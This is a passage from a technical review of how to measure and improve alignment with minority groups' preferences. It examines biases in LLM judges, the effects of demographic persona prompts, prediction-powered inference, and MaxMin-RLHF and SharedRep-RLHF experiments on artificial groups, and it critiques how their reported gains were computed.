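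More capable judges and larger panels help less than one might hope. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) compared eight judges on LLMBar, a set of response pairs. Swapping the order of the two responses changed the verdict in 32% of cases for the small model Qwen3-1.7B, and still did so in 12% to 15% of cases for stronger models from the company MiniMax. A measure of bias towards padded answers fell from 0.547 to about 0.13 with the stronger judges.

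A panel of nine judges who are each right 65% of the time would reach the right majority verdict 83% of the time if their errors were independent, but only 65% of the time if they all made the same errors. In the same study, formulas that assumed independence missed the real accuracy of panels of identical judges by a median of 8 to 9 points, while formulas that allowed for correlated errors missed it by less than 1 point.

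### Telling a judge whom to represent

One way to score the worst-off group is to tell the judge to answer as a member of that group. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* is the most thorough test of this so far. It used 23 open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on three tasks in which several people had rated each text on a five-point scale.

| Task | Texts | Ratings | Annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intimacy of tweets | 1,992 | 11,355 | 237 |
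| Offensiveness of Reddit comments | 1,500 | 12,489 | 251 |
| Politeness of work emails | 3,718 | 23,896 | 483 |

For each text, the researchers compared the probabilities a model gave to each rating with the ratings from a group, using the same alignment measure as OpinionQA, which is based on earth mover's distance. They measured alignment once with no profile in the prompt and once with a profile such as "you are Black" or "you are a woman", then subtracted the first score from the second. A positive difference means that the profile brought the model's ratings closer to those of the group it named.

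Without a profile, most models were closest to White and college-educated annotators and about equally close to men and women. Adding a profile helped for every group in base models, which haven't had instruction tuning, the further training that makes a model follow requests. In instruction-tuned models, the kind people use as judges, profiles helped for White people, men, and people with a college degree or only a high-school education. They hurt for Black and Asian people, women, and people with graduate degrees.

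The largest loss for a single attribute was 0.033, for Black annotators. On a five-point scale, this is like moving 13% of the ratings one step further from where they should be. On offensiveness, the loss was 0.074 for Black annotators and 0.087 for Black women. The loss for Black women is like moving 35% of the ratings one step further away. On politeness, profiles harmed no minority group.

The paper describes this as a shift towards majority groups and away from minority groups. That fits the results for race, but people with only a high-school education gained while those with graduate degrees lost, which isn't the usual pattern of disadvantage.

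The next table suggests what goes wrong. On a scale from 0 to 1, it compares how far each group's actual average rating was from the overall average with how far the profile moved the instruction-tuned judges.

| | Offensiveness: real difference | Offensiveness: shift from profile | Politeness: real difference | Politeness: shift from profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 | −0.001 | +0.051 |
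| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 | +0.028 | +0.003 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 | −0.027 | +0.029 |
| Men | +0.006 | −0.004 | +0.005 | +0.020 |
| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 | +0.001 | +0.009 |

Women found the comments about as offensive as everyone else did, but the judges predicted more offence when the profile said "woman". For Black annotators, the judges shifted their ratings in the right direction but by about 50% too much. The judges initially rated the emails' politeness too low, so almost any upward shift made them more accurate, including the shift for Asian annotators, who rated the emails lower than average. Greater accuracy after adding a profile may therefore have little to do with the group it names.

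Larger models matched people better overall, but they were no better at using a profile. The correlation between model size (on a log scale) and the benefit of a profile was 0.016.

The researchers checked several other explanations. A group with many raters per text has more spread-out ratings, which are easier to match, so they repeated the comparison between groups using one randomly chosen rating per group and text. The gaps shrank, but every instruction-tuned model was still closer to White annotators than to Black ones. When they counted only whether the judge's top choice was the group's most common rating, the effect of a profile had the same direction as before for 14 of the 16 groups. Resampling the annotators as well as the models gave a 95% interval of 0.020 to 0.048 for the loss among Black annotators.

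The benefit to White people and men is less certain than the harm to minority groups, because it appeared with only one of the two prompt wordings. When the researchers rewrote the prompt as an interview in which the model states its own identity, profiles hurt all 16 groups.

Adding detail to the profile doesn't seem to help. Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, started with profiles of age and gender and added education, decision style and background. As the profiles grew, the internal representations of different profiles moved closer together, and in one model the average distance fell by about 60%. They also checked whether pairs of groups that disagree strongly in real life also disagree when a model plays both. The correlations between real and simulated disagreement were weak or negative on OpinionQA and two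 other datasets, one about moral dilemmas and one about the appeal of websites. A judge that understates real disagreements will make a shared model look fairer than it is, because the groups will seem to want the same things.

### Why other studies found little bias

Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, reached the much more reassuring conclusion that under-representing particular groups "is not a substantial concern" when researchers use language models to label data. They had GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash label texts in four tasks and calculated how often each model gave the same label as an individual annotator. The predicted probability of agreement ranged only from 0.46 to 0.55 across demographic groups. The groups that the models agreed with more often varied by dataset, and how much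 people disagreed about a text predicted whether a model would agree with an annotator far better than the annotator's demographics did.

The study's models had no demographic profile in the prompt, so it can't contradict the finding that profiles backfire. It only measures which groups a judge resembles by default. Two of its four tasks use the same Reddit comments and emails as *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, and on those tasks the two studies largely agree. In both, models tended to be closer to White annotators on offensiveness and politeness, and to college-educated annotators on politeness but not on offensiveness.

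The disagreement is partly about how large a difference has to be before it matters, but it also depends on how annotators are grouped. Brown and colleagues put all non-white annotators in one group, although Black annotators' offensiveness ratings were well above average and Asian annotators' were close to average. If a judge matched Black annotators' ratings especially poorly, that would be hard to see in the combined group's results.

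Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026), in *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, also found "relatively flat" errors across groups in three datasets, on irony, sarcasm and hate speech. None of their 21 tests for differences between groups was significant after correction for multiple tests. But they sampled only about 1,000 ratings per dataset. On sarcasm, the judge was wrong 38% of the time for Black evaluators and 23% to 30% of the time for the other ethnic groups. Black evaluators supplied about 114 of the sarcasm ratings, estimated from their share of random samples. With so few ratings and the strict threshold that 21 tests require, a real gap of 10 percentage points would reach significance only about one time in six.

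The size and direction of the scoring error depend on the task, the judge and the prompt. The evidence therefore doesn't support a general rule that judges fail minorities, or that they treat groups alike, and researchers can't reuse a correction from someone else's study.

Errors seem to grow as groups get narrower. In *From Fallback to Frontline*, Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to predict what share of a group would object to each conversation in DICES. Its error rose steadily as they combined more attributes to define the group, and was generally higher for less common racial groups. Part of this may come from noise in the human ratings. The researchers treated the average of a group's raters as the truth, but if raters split evenly, that average has a mean squared error of 0.025 with ten raters and 0.005 with fifty. Even a perfect judge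 would therefore show more error for groups with fewer raters.

They also found that one model estimate of the share of women who would object to a toxic comment was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own answers. This makes a model attractive when the alternative is asking a handful of people. But an average of so few answers is imprecise. When women are evenly divided on a comment, the average of four answers is typically off by 25 percentage points. People were also better than most models at predicting where men and non-binary people would differ, and this kind of difference determines who is worst off. Telling a model to reason first often made its estimates worse, because it began applying its own definition of toxicity instead of estimating what the group would say.

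### Whose opinions reward models favour

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, gives a reason to doubt that replacing a distrusted reward model with another is enough. She used seven open reward models to score each possible answer to the questions from OpinionQA, converted the rewards into shares, and compared these with the answers of 60 groups.

How closely a reward model matched people overall depended mainly on the model. In the same kind of test on PRISM, alignment with all respondents ranged from 0.732 to 0.930. But on OpinionQA, the groups matched best and worst were largely the same across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The models best matched people from the American South and people with less formal education. Rankings were most similar across models for groups defined by income (0.91) or political party (0.83), less similar for ethnicity (0.3) and almost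 unrelated for citizenship (0.05). Elle found no evidence that adding a description of a group to the prompt could steer the rewards towards it.

If this holds generally, switching reward models may change every score but still leave the same group scoring lowest, for reasons that have little to do with the language model being tested.

Three of the seven models came from the same project, OpenAssistant, so the sample is not very independent. The method could also produce some of the shared ranking, because closely spaced rewards turn into nearly equal shares, which tend to be closer to the answers of a group whose members disagree. Ranking the 60 groups by their alignment with a baseline that gives every answer an equal share would show how much of the pattern comes from this effect.

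### Checking a judge before relying on it

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a judge is a reasonable substitute for a human annotator. It repeatedly draws a panel of at least three human labels for each item, replaces one with the judge's, and measures how much disagreement on the panel rises. By default, the judge passes if the increase is less than 10%, allowing for sampling error. Across 18 models and 20 datasets, judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations, or in 95 with the prompt that worked best for each judge.

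Passing the test on the whole pool is weak evidence that a judge agrees with a minority. In the earlier example, if the majority supplies 90% of the labels, the judge's overall agreement is 78.5%, close to its 80% agreement with the majority. Omar and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest running the test within each group. But every item then needs at least three annotators from the group, and in the data behind *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, many texts had only one Black or Asian annotator.

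### Correcting the judge with a small human sample

Prediction-powered inference uses the judge and corrects its average error. The judge scores a large set of comparisons, and members of the group score a random sample of them. For each group, the estimate is

$$\hat{w}=\bar{h}_n+\lambda\,\big(\bar{f}_N-\bar{f}_n\big)$$

where $\bar{h}_n$ is the human average on the $n$ sampled comparisons, $\bar{f}_n$ is the judge's average on the same sample, and $\bar{f}_N$ is the judge's average on the whole set. Suppose the judge favours the new model in 53% of all comparisons. In the sample, people favour it 62% of the time and the judge 55%. The judge's average suggests that the sample was 2 points too kind to the new model, so with $\lambda=1$ the estimate is $62-2=60\%$. With $\lambda=0$ we would ignore the judge and report 62%.

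This works even if the judge is biased or shares its errors with the training signal, because the sample measures the error directly. But the people must belong to the group being measured, because a correction from the whole population doesn't remove differences in the judge's error between groups. In the earlier example, the judge's average is 4 points too low for the majority and 7 too low for the minority. If the majority supplies 90% of the human labels, a single correction of 4.3 points gives 60.3% and 57.3%, which leaves the false gap of 3 points unchanged. People must also judge the trained model's responses, since training may have changed which errors the judge makes.

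A judge reduces the variance least where it is least accurate. *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata, 2026) shows that with the best choice of $\lambda$, the variance is $1-\rho^2$ times the variance with human labels alone, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the human and judge scores. The table applies this formula to the example with random errors, for 200 independent human labels per group and a very large number of judge scores.

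| | Majority (80% agreement) | Minority (65% agreement) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error, human labels only | 3.5 points | 3.5 points |
| Standard error, $\lambda=1$ | 3.1 points | 4.2 points |
| Standard error, best $\lambda$ | 2.8 points | 3.3 points |
| Human labels needed for the same precision without the judge | 308 | 219 |

For the minority, using the judge with $\lambda=1$ is worse than ignoring it. With the best $\lambda$, tens of thousands of automatic scores add about as much information as 19 more people would.

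Researchers can get more from the judge by recalibrating its scores to match human labels from other groups, then correcting the result with the target group's own sample. Emmenegger and colleagues prove that with large samples this beats ordinary tuning of $\lambda$ only if the relation between judge scores and human labels isn't a straight line. A judge that only names a winner has two possible scores, and any two points lie on a straight line, so recalibration can't improve on tuning $\lambda$. Asking the judge for a graded score makes an improvement possible, though not certain.

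Mehrotra and colleagues tested correction by group on ratings of politeness and offensiveness, with GPT-5.2 as the judge. They took 1,000 ratings per task and used at most 200 human labels. One version chose the labels at random. Another, perspective-driven inference, predicted where the judge would be wrong and collected more labels there. GPT-5.2 did worst with people aged 50 and over. The table shows the average error for this group in percentage points, and how often in 20 trials the 95% interval contained the right answer.

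| | Politeness: error | Politeness: interval correct | Offensiveness: error | Offensiveness: interval correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no examples | 11.5 | 90% | 27.9 | 15% |
| GPT-5.2, ten examples | 16.3 | 75% | 24.5 | 35% |
| GPT-5.2, told the annotator's profile | 12.9 | 85% | 28.4 | 15% |
| Correction, random labels | 13.6 | 85% | 5.6 | 90% |
| Correction, targeted labels | 11.2 | 95% | 5.2 | 95% |

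Correction cut the error on offensiveness from at least 24 points to between 5 and 6, but it barely helped on politeness. This is probably because politeness had only 9 to 12 labels from people over 50, too few to correct much, while offensiveness had about 22 to 26.

Targeting did little better than random selection, and the difference between 90% and 95% is a single trial out of 20. For offensiveness, targeting also raised the average error across the three age groups from 3.9 points with random labels to 6.0, because the error for the youngest group tripled. It did not always favour small groups either. On the same task, Black annotators supplied an average of 6.8 labels with targeting, compared with 9.0 with random selection.

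The "right answer" in these trials is also uncertain, because it is the average of all a group's ratings in the dataset, and people over 50 supplied only about 46 of the 1,000 politeness ratings. The intervals show how well the method recovers the opinion of those annotators, who may not be typical of people over 50.

The theory behind the intervals also assumes large samples. In the sarcasm data, the nominal 95% intervals from correction with random labels contained the true value in only 75% of trials for evaluators of mixed ethnicity. To estimate the minority's win rate to within 5 points in the earlier example, researchers would need about 340 independent human judgements with the judge and about 370 without it.

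## Testing methods on artificial groups

Estimating one group's win rate to within 5 points can take hundreds of human judgements, and researchers still don't know how much better the group could have been served. They can avoid both problems by inventing the groups and deciding what each one prefers. They then know the right answer to every comparison, can generate as many comparisons as they like, and can calculate exactly how far a model falls short. They can also change the minority's share of the data while holding everything else fixed, whereas real groups of different sizes usually also differ in what they ask and how consistently they answer.

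A drawback of artificial groups is that researchers choose how much the groups disagree, which largely determines how much a method can gain. Suppose a majority and a minority disagree on a share $d$ of preference pairs. A shared model that always predicts the majority's choice is right for the minority on $1-d$ of the pairs. If it instead predicts each group's choice on half of the disputed pairs, it is right for each group on $1-d/2$. The minority's accuracy rises by $d/2$, which is 30 percentage points if the groups disagree on 60% of pairs and 5 points if they disagree on 10%.

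### Rules, instructions and personas

The simplest way to create an artificial group is to write a rule for what it prefers. In a small experiment, Chakraborty and colleagues had GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, continue film reviews from the IMDb website. One group always preferred the continuation that a sentiment classifier rated as more positive, and the other always preferred the shorter one. These preferences are compatible, because a review can be both short and positive. The experiment can therefore show whether training leaves a group poorly served, but not how it balances groups with conflicting preferences.

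Instructions to a simulated annotator can produce real opposition. Jang and colleagues (2023) did this for *Personalized Soups*, a method that trains a model for each preference and then merges the models' parameters. Chakraborty and colleagues reused the dataset for their larger experiment, with GPT-4 choosing between responses according to one of six instructions, which form three opposed pairs:

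- Difficulty: choose a response that an elementary school student could easily understand, or one that only a PhD student in the field could understand.
- Length: choose a concise response, or a very informative one that leaves out no background.
- Tone: choose a friendly, witty response, or an unfriendly one.

It is hard to think of a real community that wants unfriendly answers, but the pair does guarantee a conflict.

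A third approach gives each simulated annotator a whole identity. For *PERSONA*, Castricato and colleagues (2024) generated synthetic profiles based on US census data and had a language model give feedback as each person. Such profiles are more like a real population, since two personas can share a religion but differ in age and income. Their preferences are still a model's guesses, though, so they may be unrealistic even when the mix of profiles is realistic. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* found that adding a profile can make those guesses less accurate.

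### How MaxMin-RLHF works

MaxMin-RLHF, the method of Chakraborty and colleagues, does not need to be told who belongs to which group. It needs only the number of groups and a record of which annotator made each choice. The clustering uses expectation-maximization:

1. Start with one reward model per group.
2. For each annotator, calculate how probable all of that person's choices are under each reward model, by multiplying the Bradley-Terry probabilities. Assign the person to the model that gives the highest product.
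3. Retrain each reward model on the preference pairs of the people assigned to it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the result settles.

Suppose an annotator has made three choices. The first reward model gives those choices probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and the second gives them 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7. The products are 0.336 and 0.14, so the annotator joins the first group, even though the second model gave the last choice a higher probability.

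The method then tunes the language model. Before each update, it estimates the average reward that each group's reward model gives to the language model's current responses. It uses PPO, with the usual KL penalty, to raise the reward of the group with the lowest average. Each update therefore targets a single group, while the method of Ramesh and colleagues gradually shifts the group weights.

Each reward model has an arbitrary constant that affects which group has the lowest average, and the published algorithm has no step that puts the reward models on a common scale.

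### What happens to the minority's reward

In the GPT-2 experiment, 80% of the preference data came from the group that wanted positive reviews and 20% from the group that wanted short ones. Ordinary training with a single reward model produced reviews that were very positive but long. MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were positive and short, as measured by the same rules that defined the groups.

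The larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and 10,000 instructions from a public dataset. Each group had 40 simulated users, 30 for training and 10 for testing. With two groups of equal size, the clustering assigned every user to the correct group after the fourth iteration.

Chakraborty and colleagues also trained single reward models on different mixtures of the two difficulty groups. In the table, the majority wants simple answers and the minority wants PhD-level ones. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

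| Majority to minority | Accuracy for majority | Accuracy for minority | Accuracy on data with the same mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.668 | 0.704 | 0.686 |
| 2:1 | 0.728 | 0.488 | 0.648 |
| 6:1 | 0.724 | 0.452 | 0.685 |
| 10:1 | 0.716 | 0.420 | 0.689 |

The minority's accuracy falls from 0.704 to 0.42, which is worse than guessing. All the accuracies are multiples of 1/250, so each group probably had 250 test pairs. If those pairs were independent, the standard error of the fall would be about 4 points, so a 28-point fall is very unlikely to be due to chance.

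A developer who tested on data with the same mix as the training data would not notice this, because the last column is almost the same at 10:1 as at 1:1. The paper's own "total" falls from 0.686 to 0.568, but only because it weights the two groups equally.

The first row also shows that the groups are less opposed than their instructions suggest. When two groups disagree about a pair, a single reward model is right for exactly one of them, so if they disagreed about every pair, its accuracies for the two groups would add up to 1. They add up to 1.372, so if both groups judged the same test pairs, they must have agreed on at least about 37% of them. Presumably one response was sometimes better regardless of the reader's education.

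### Where the 33% gain comes from

The main claim for MaxMin-RLHF is that it raised the win rate for minority groups by 33%. The conference version of the paper does not state this figure, but its win rates suggest where the figure came from. GPT-4 compared each tuned model's responses to 50 test prompts with those of the original Tulu2-7B, judging them by each group's preference. The table gives the win rates in percent. The single-reward models were trained on different mixtures, with the second group in each pair as the minority.

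| | Simple | PhD-level | Concise | Informative | Friendly | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.50 | **60.00** | 54.50 | 56.00 | 57.78 | 55.56 |
| Single reward, 1:1 | 56.00 | 51.97 | 53.73 | 54.00 | 55.85 | 52.62 |
| Single reward, 2:1 | 57.78 | 44.00 | 55.55 | 51.72 | 55.56 | 48.89 |
| Single reward, 6:1 | 54.81 | 48.00 | 52.14 | 49.40 | 58.06 | 46.67 |
| Single reward, 10:1 | 55.11 | **45.08** | 53.96 | 45.98 | 56.00 | 45.00 |

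In the PhD-level column, 60.00 is 33% more than 45.08, a difference of 14.9 percentage points. So the headline figure seems to be a relative gain, taken from the most favourable of three datasets and measured against the most unbalanced baseline. The same comparison gives relative gains of 22% for the informative group and 23% for the unfriendly one.

The baseline matters more than the choice between percent and points. The paper describes the clustering data as 60 training users divided evenly between two groups, and it reports only one MaxMin-RLHF model per dataset. That model therefore appears to have learned from balanced data, while the 10:1 baseline had few minority users to learn from. A comparison between them mixes the effect of the max-min objective with the effect of collecting more data from the minority. The 1:1 baseline has the same balance as MaxMin-RLHF, and against it the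 gains for the second group are 8.0, 2.0 and 2.9 points. (With equal numbers of users, neither group is a minority any more.)

The gains for the worst-off group are smaller still in two of the three datasets. The lowest group win rate rose from 51.97 under the 1:1 baseline to 57.50 under MaxMin-RLHF in the first dataset, from 53.73 to 54.50 in the second, and from 52.62 to 55.56 in the third, or by 5.5, 0.8 and 2.9 points. On difficulty and length, MaxMin-RLHF's lowest win rate belongs to the first group, which was the majority in the other experiments.

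With one comparison for each of the 50 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 7 points. By Wang's rule of thumb, the difference between two models tested on the same prompts has a similar standard error. The 95% interval for the largest gain over the 1:1 baseline would then run from about −6 to 22 points. The other two gains are well within sampling error. MaxMin-RLHF beat this baseline in all six columns, which is mildly encouraging, but the six results are not independent because the columns share prompts and each pair of columns shares a model.

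The uncertainty is hard to estimate because the number of comparisons is unclear. A win rate of 51.97% is impossible with 50 or fewer comparisons, even if a tie counts as half a win. Without half-wins, it requires at least 127. Other figures fit totals such as 45 (57.78%) or 31 (58.06%). Perhaps some prompts had several comparisons and some ties were left out. With 127 independent comparisons, the standard error would be 4.4 points, and the 8-point gain would still not be significant. Comparisons on the same prompt would also be correlated, which would lower the effective sample size.

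GPT-4 both simulated the annotators and judged the results, so the evaluation is circular. This matters less than usual for the artificial groups, because their members are simulated too. The group that wants PhD-level answers, for example, is GPT-4 following an instruction, so GPT-4 can hardly misjudge what that group prefers. But the win rates cannot show whether real PhD students would have preferred the answers.

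It is also unclear whether the test prompts given to the tuned model included the group's instruction. Each preference prompt begins "Generate/Choose a response", wording that covers both generating a response and choosing one. If the instruction was included, the test measured a model conditioned on the group, although the objective is meant for a single model shared by all groups.

### When the minority is very small

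The paper has no Tulu2-7B results for MaxMin-RLHF trained on unbalanced data, which the method was designed to handle. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) tested MaxMin-RLHF on unbalanced data with smaller models, repeating the film-review experiment with minority shares from 1% to 20%. MaxMin-RLHF served the minority worse as the minority's share shrank, and the two groups came close to parity only when that share reached about 20%, the share used in the original GPT-2 experiment.

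The likely reason is that MaxMin-RLHF trains a separate reward model for each group, so a tiny group gets a poor one. Aiming for the minimum doesn't help if the estimate of who is at the minimum is wrong. SharedRep-RLHF, the alternative that Mukherjee and colleagues propose, keeps the max-min objective but lets groups share part of the reward model:

$$r_u(x,y)=\phi(x,y)^{\top}B\,w_u$$

Here $\phi(x,y)$ is a list of features that a language model extracts from the prompt and response. The matrix $B$ turns these features into $K$ shared traits, and $w_u$ contains the weights that group $u$ gives to those traits. Everyone's preference pairs help train $B$, while $w_u$ depends on the group's own pairs.

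Mukherjee and colleagues compared the two methods on three tasks. In each, a formula combining automatic scores defined what the groups wanted.

| Task | Majority wants | Minority wants |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Brevity | Positive sentiment (70%) and brevity (30%) |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | Brevity (80%) and correctness (20%) | Socratic, step-by-step explanation (80%) and correctness (20%) |
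| Dialogue (Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data) | Harmlessness (70%) and helpfulness (30%) | Helpfulness |

The groups share a preference in every task, and SharedRep-RLHF is designed to exploit shared preferences. The tests do not measure how often real groups share preferences in this way.

The next table gives the minority's average score on the first two tasks. The last row shows a model trained with the true scores instead of learned rewards.

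| Minority share | Reviews: MaxMin | Reviews: SharedRep | Mathematics: MaxMin | Mathematics: SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | **0.687** | 0.239 | **0.310** |
| 5% | 0.628 | **0.690** | 0.137 | **0.288** |
| 10% | 0.647 | **0.706** | 0.194 | **0.293** |
| 15% | not tested | not tested | **0.317** | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | **0.725** | **0.296** | 0.270 |
| True scores | 0.808 | 0.808 | 0.415 | 0.415 |

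SharedRep-RLHF does better than MaxMin-RLHF whenever the minority supplies 10% of the data or less. On film reviews with a 1% minority, it closes almost half of the gap between MaxMin-RLHF and the model trained on true scores. On mathematics, MaxMin-RLHF achieves better minority scores at 15% and 20%. Mukherjee and colleagues say this comes at the majority's expense. That fits the results at 20%, but at 15% the majority also scored slightly higher with MaxMin-RLHF (0.538 against 0.530).

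The paper's headline gain of up to 20% in win rate comes from mathematics with a 5% minority, where the minority's win rate rose from 4.93% to 25.32%. Both rates are below 50% because the opponent was the model trained on true scores. The Tulu2-7B results used an untuned model as the opponent, so the two sets of win rates are not comparable.

MaxMin-RLHF's result with a 5% minority looks unusually bad. Its minority score was 0.137, lower than the 0.239 it reached with a 1% minority, although more minority data should help. Its majority score at 5% was 0.687, so the model seems to have served the majority almost exclusively, the opposite of the method's objective. The reported margins are only 0.002 to 0.003, far too small to explain the drop, and they probably leave out the variation between training runs. Repeating the training with several random seeds would show whether the 20-point gain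 is typical or the result of one bad MaxMin-RLHF run.

### The minority is not always worst off

Mukherjee and colleagues mostly report the minority's scores, but the max-min objective is about the worst-off group. On film reviews, the majority scored lower than the minority under MaxMin-RLHF at every minority share. With a 1% minority, the majority scored 0.445 and the minority 0.590. SharedRep-RLHF raised these to 0.693 and 0.687, so the lowest score rose by 0.242, much more than the minority's gain of 0.097. Comparing the two groups' scores is somewhat arbitrary, since one measures only brevity and the other mostly sentiment.

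On dialogue, SharedRep-RLHF instead lowered the worst-off group's average score. That group was again the majority, and with a 1% minority its score fell from −0.119 to −0.329, while the minority's rose from −0.038 to 0.017. However, the majority's win rate rose slightly, from 41% to 43%. A model can win more often and still have a lower average score if its losses are larger, so whether the method harmed the majority depends on the measure used.

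In the conference version of the paper, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2026) acknowledge that preference pairs leave a constant undetermined in each group's reward. They argue that the linear formula for $r_u$ restricts the rewards enough to make comparisons between groups well defined. This solves the mathematical problem, but the zero point then comes from a language model's features, which don't measure how well off anyone is.

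### Why sharing might help

The theory behind SharedRep-RLHF is less convincing than its results for small minorities. With separate reward models, the error bound for group $u$ shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N_u}$, where $N_u$ is the group's number of preference pairs. For the shared model, Mukherjee and colleagues state a bound that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the total number of pairs across all groups. For a group with 1% of the data, $1/\sqrt{N}$ is a tenth of $1/\sqrt{N_u}$.

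This bound can't hold for every group. If a group supplied only one pair, the bound would still imply an accurate reward for it as long as the other groups supplied enough, but their pairs don't show how this group weights the traits. The proof appears to go wrong where it uses an error averaged over all groups' data as a limit on each group's error.

The experiments don't test the benefit of shared traits very directly either. Each had two groups and at least two traits ($K$ was 2 for reviews and dialogue and 16 for mathematics). If the features $\phi$ are fixed, as in the theory, two traits are enough to give each group an entirely separate reward, with the first trait as the majority's reward and the second as the minority's. Sharing traits then doesn't restrict the rewards, so a perfect fit would find the same two rewards as separate training. The gains may instead come from how the shared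 layer learns during a limited number of training steps. An experiment with ten groups and three traits would be a better test, because the groups would have to share traits.

### When simple reweighting is enough

Both experiments with MaxMin-RLHF vary the size of a group. Ramesh and colleagues also varied how hard a group's preferences are to learn, using a simulation without language. Each prompt is a pair of numbers $x_1$ and $x_2$ between 0 and 1, and each response is one of eight actions, numbered 0 to 7. Two groups supply 300 preference pairs in total. The researchers compared ordinary DPO and IPO with versions reweighted by importance sampling and with their own method, averaging the results over 20 random seeds.

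| How the groups differ | Result for the worst-off group |
|---|---|
| Size only | Importance sampling comes fairly close to the max-min method |
| Difficulty only | Importance sampling is identical to ordinary training, and the max-min method does better |
| Size and difficulty | The max-min method does much better than both |

How hard a group is to learn here depends on which responses it compares. A group that compares many pairs with very different rewards is easier to learn, because those responses are easy to tell apart. A developer whose groups differ mainly in size rather than in difficulty could try importance sampling first, since it is simpler and gets most of the benefit.

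The simulation says less about disagreement than one might expect, because in its main version the two groups want the same thing. Each group's reward is a weighted sum of four features, and the second group has the features in a different order, with its weights reordered to match. Working through the published formulas gives the same reward for both groups:

$$r=a\big(\cos\pi x_1+\cos\pi x_2\big)+\frac{3}{a}\big(\sin\pi x_1+\sin\pi x_2\big),\qquad a=1+\frac{y}{8}$$

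where $y$ is the number of the action. The conflict arises because the model must use one set of weights for both groups. The first group's correct weights are (1, 3, 1, 3) and the second's are (3, 1, 3, 1), so whatever suits one group misleads the model about the other. With separate weights, it could serve both perfectly.

So this tests how to divide a limited model between groups, which is the problem a group-conditioned model faces. It does not show what happens when a shared model cannot satisfy every group. Ramesh and colleagues also tried two other ways of arranging the features.

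### What transfers to people

Training on pooled data can fail a minority while overall accuracy barely changes. This finding is the most likely to carry over to real groups, because it follows from how averages work and does not depend on using GPT-4 to simulate the annotators. The sizes of the gains are much less likely to carry over, because they depend on how much disagreement the researchers built into the artificial groups.

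The 20% threshold does not apply to all datasets either, because how well a reward model learns a group's preferences depends mainly on how many judgements the group supplies, not on its share of the data. A 20% minority in a dataset of 1,000 pairs supplies 200 judgements, while a 1% minority in a dataset of a million pairs supplies 10,000.

Clustering will be harder with real people than with artificial groups. Suppose that on each of ten pairs, members of one group choose A with probability 0.95 and members of another with probability 0.05. Counting each person's choices puts almost everyone in the right group. If the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, which seems more realistic for a demographic difference, the same count puts about 27% of people in the wrong group. With 41 pairs per person, the average in PRISM, the error is still about 10%. These error rates assume that both groups' probabilities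 are known, whereas expectation-maximization has to estimate them from people it may have put in the wrong group.

Both MaxMin-RLHF and SharedRep-RLHF also put each annotator in exactly one group. Real people belong to several groups at once, defined by age, religion and profession, and what they want can depend on the question. Someone might want a short answer about a train timetable and a long one about a diagnosis. If a method assigns that person to the "concise" group, it will misread their preference about the diagnosis. The theory for SharedRep-RLHF assumes that the groups are known and don't overlap. When the groups are unknown, Mukherjee and colleagues suggest first clustering people with the procedure from MaxMin-RLHF, but any clustering mistakes would affect every later step.

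The members of an artificial group built from a single rule also all agree with each other, so tests on such groups can't show whether a method raises a group's average by serving only its largest faction.

For these reasons, failures on artificial groups are more informative than successes. If a method can't help a minority with perfectly consistent preferences and correct labels, it probably won't help a real one with the same amount of data. A success shows that the method can work under nearly ideal conditions.

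As a compromise, researchers could use real people and control only the size of their groups. They could take two groups from PRISM or Community Alignment, set aside some members of each for testing, and train on mixtures in which one group's share falls from 50% to 1%. The disagreement within and between the groups would be real, although scores for small groups would still be noisy. As a control, researchers could repeat the experiment after dividing the same people into two groups at random. If a method still seems to help the smaller group, the improvement probably comes from something other than learning that group's preferences better.

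## Finding out whether the method caused the gain

Suppose a developer trains one model in the ordinary way and another with a max-min method, and a large test with people shows that the second has a higher score for its worst-off group. The two models usually differ in more than their objectives. The developer may have given the second one more data, tried more settings for it or stopped its training at a better point, and any of these could have produced the gain.

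| Rival explanation | Control |
|---|---|
| More data, or better balanced data | Train every method on the same preference pairs for the same number of steps |
| Extra weight on small groups | Add a baseline that weights each group by the inverse of its size |
| More tuning | Try equally many settings for every method |
| A better choice of checkpoint (a saved version of the model from some point in training) | Choose every method's checkpoint by the same validation score |
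| A general improvement | Report every group's change, and run a placebo test |
| Longer or more agreeable answers | Limit length, compare answers of similar length, and test accuracy separately |

### Data, training time and style

Most comparisons with MaxMin-RLHF mixed the effects of its objective and balanced data, and data alone can have a large effect. *ProME* (2026) kept most of an image classifier fixed and changed only the group-balanced data for its last layer. Worst-group accuracy changed by 18.68 points on the waterbird photographs, where the smallest training group has 56 images, and by 1.83 points on the celebrity photographs, where the smallest group has 1,387.

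Some methods also train for longer. *PAFO* (2026) describes taking a reward model trained on everyone's preference pairs and training it further on the minority's pairs. A fair baseline would get the same number of extra steps on everyone's pairs.

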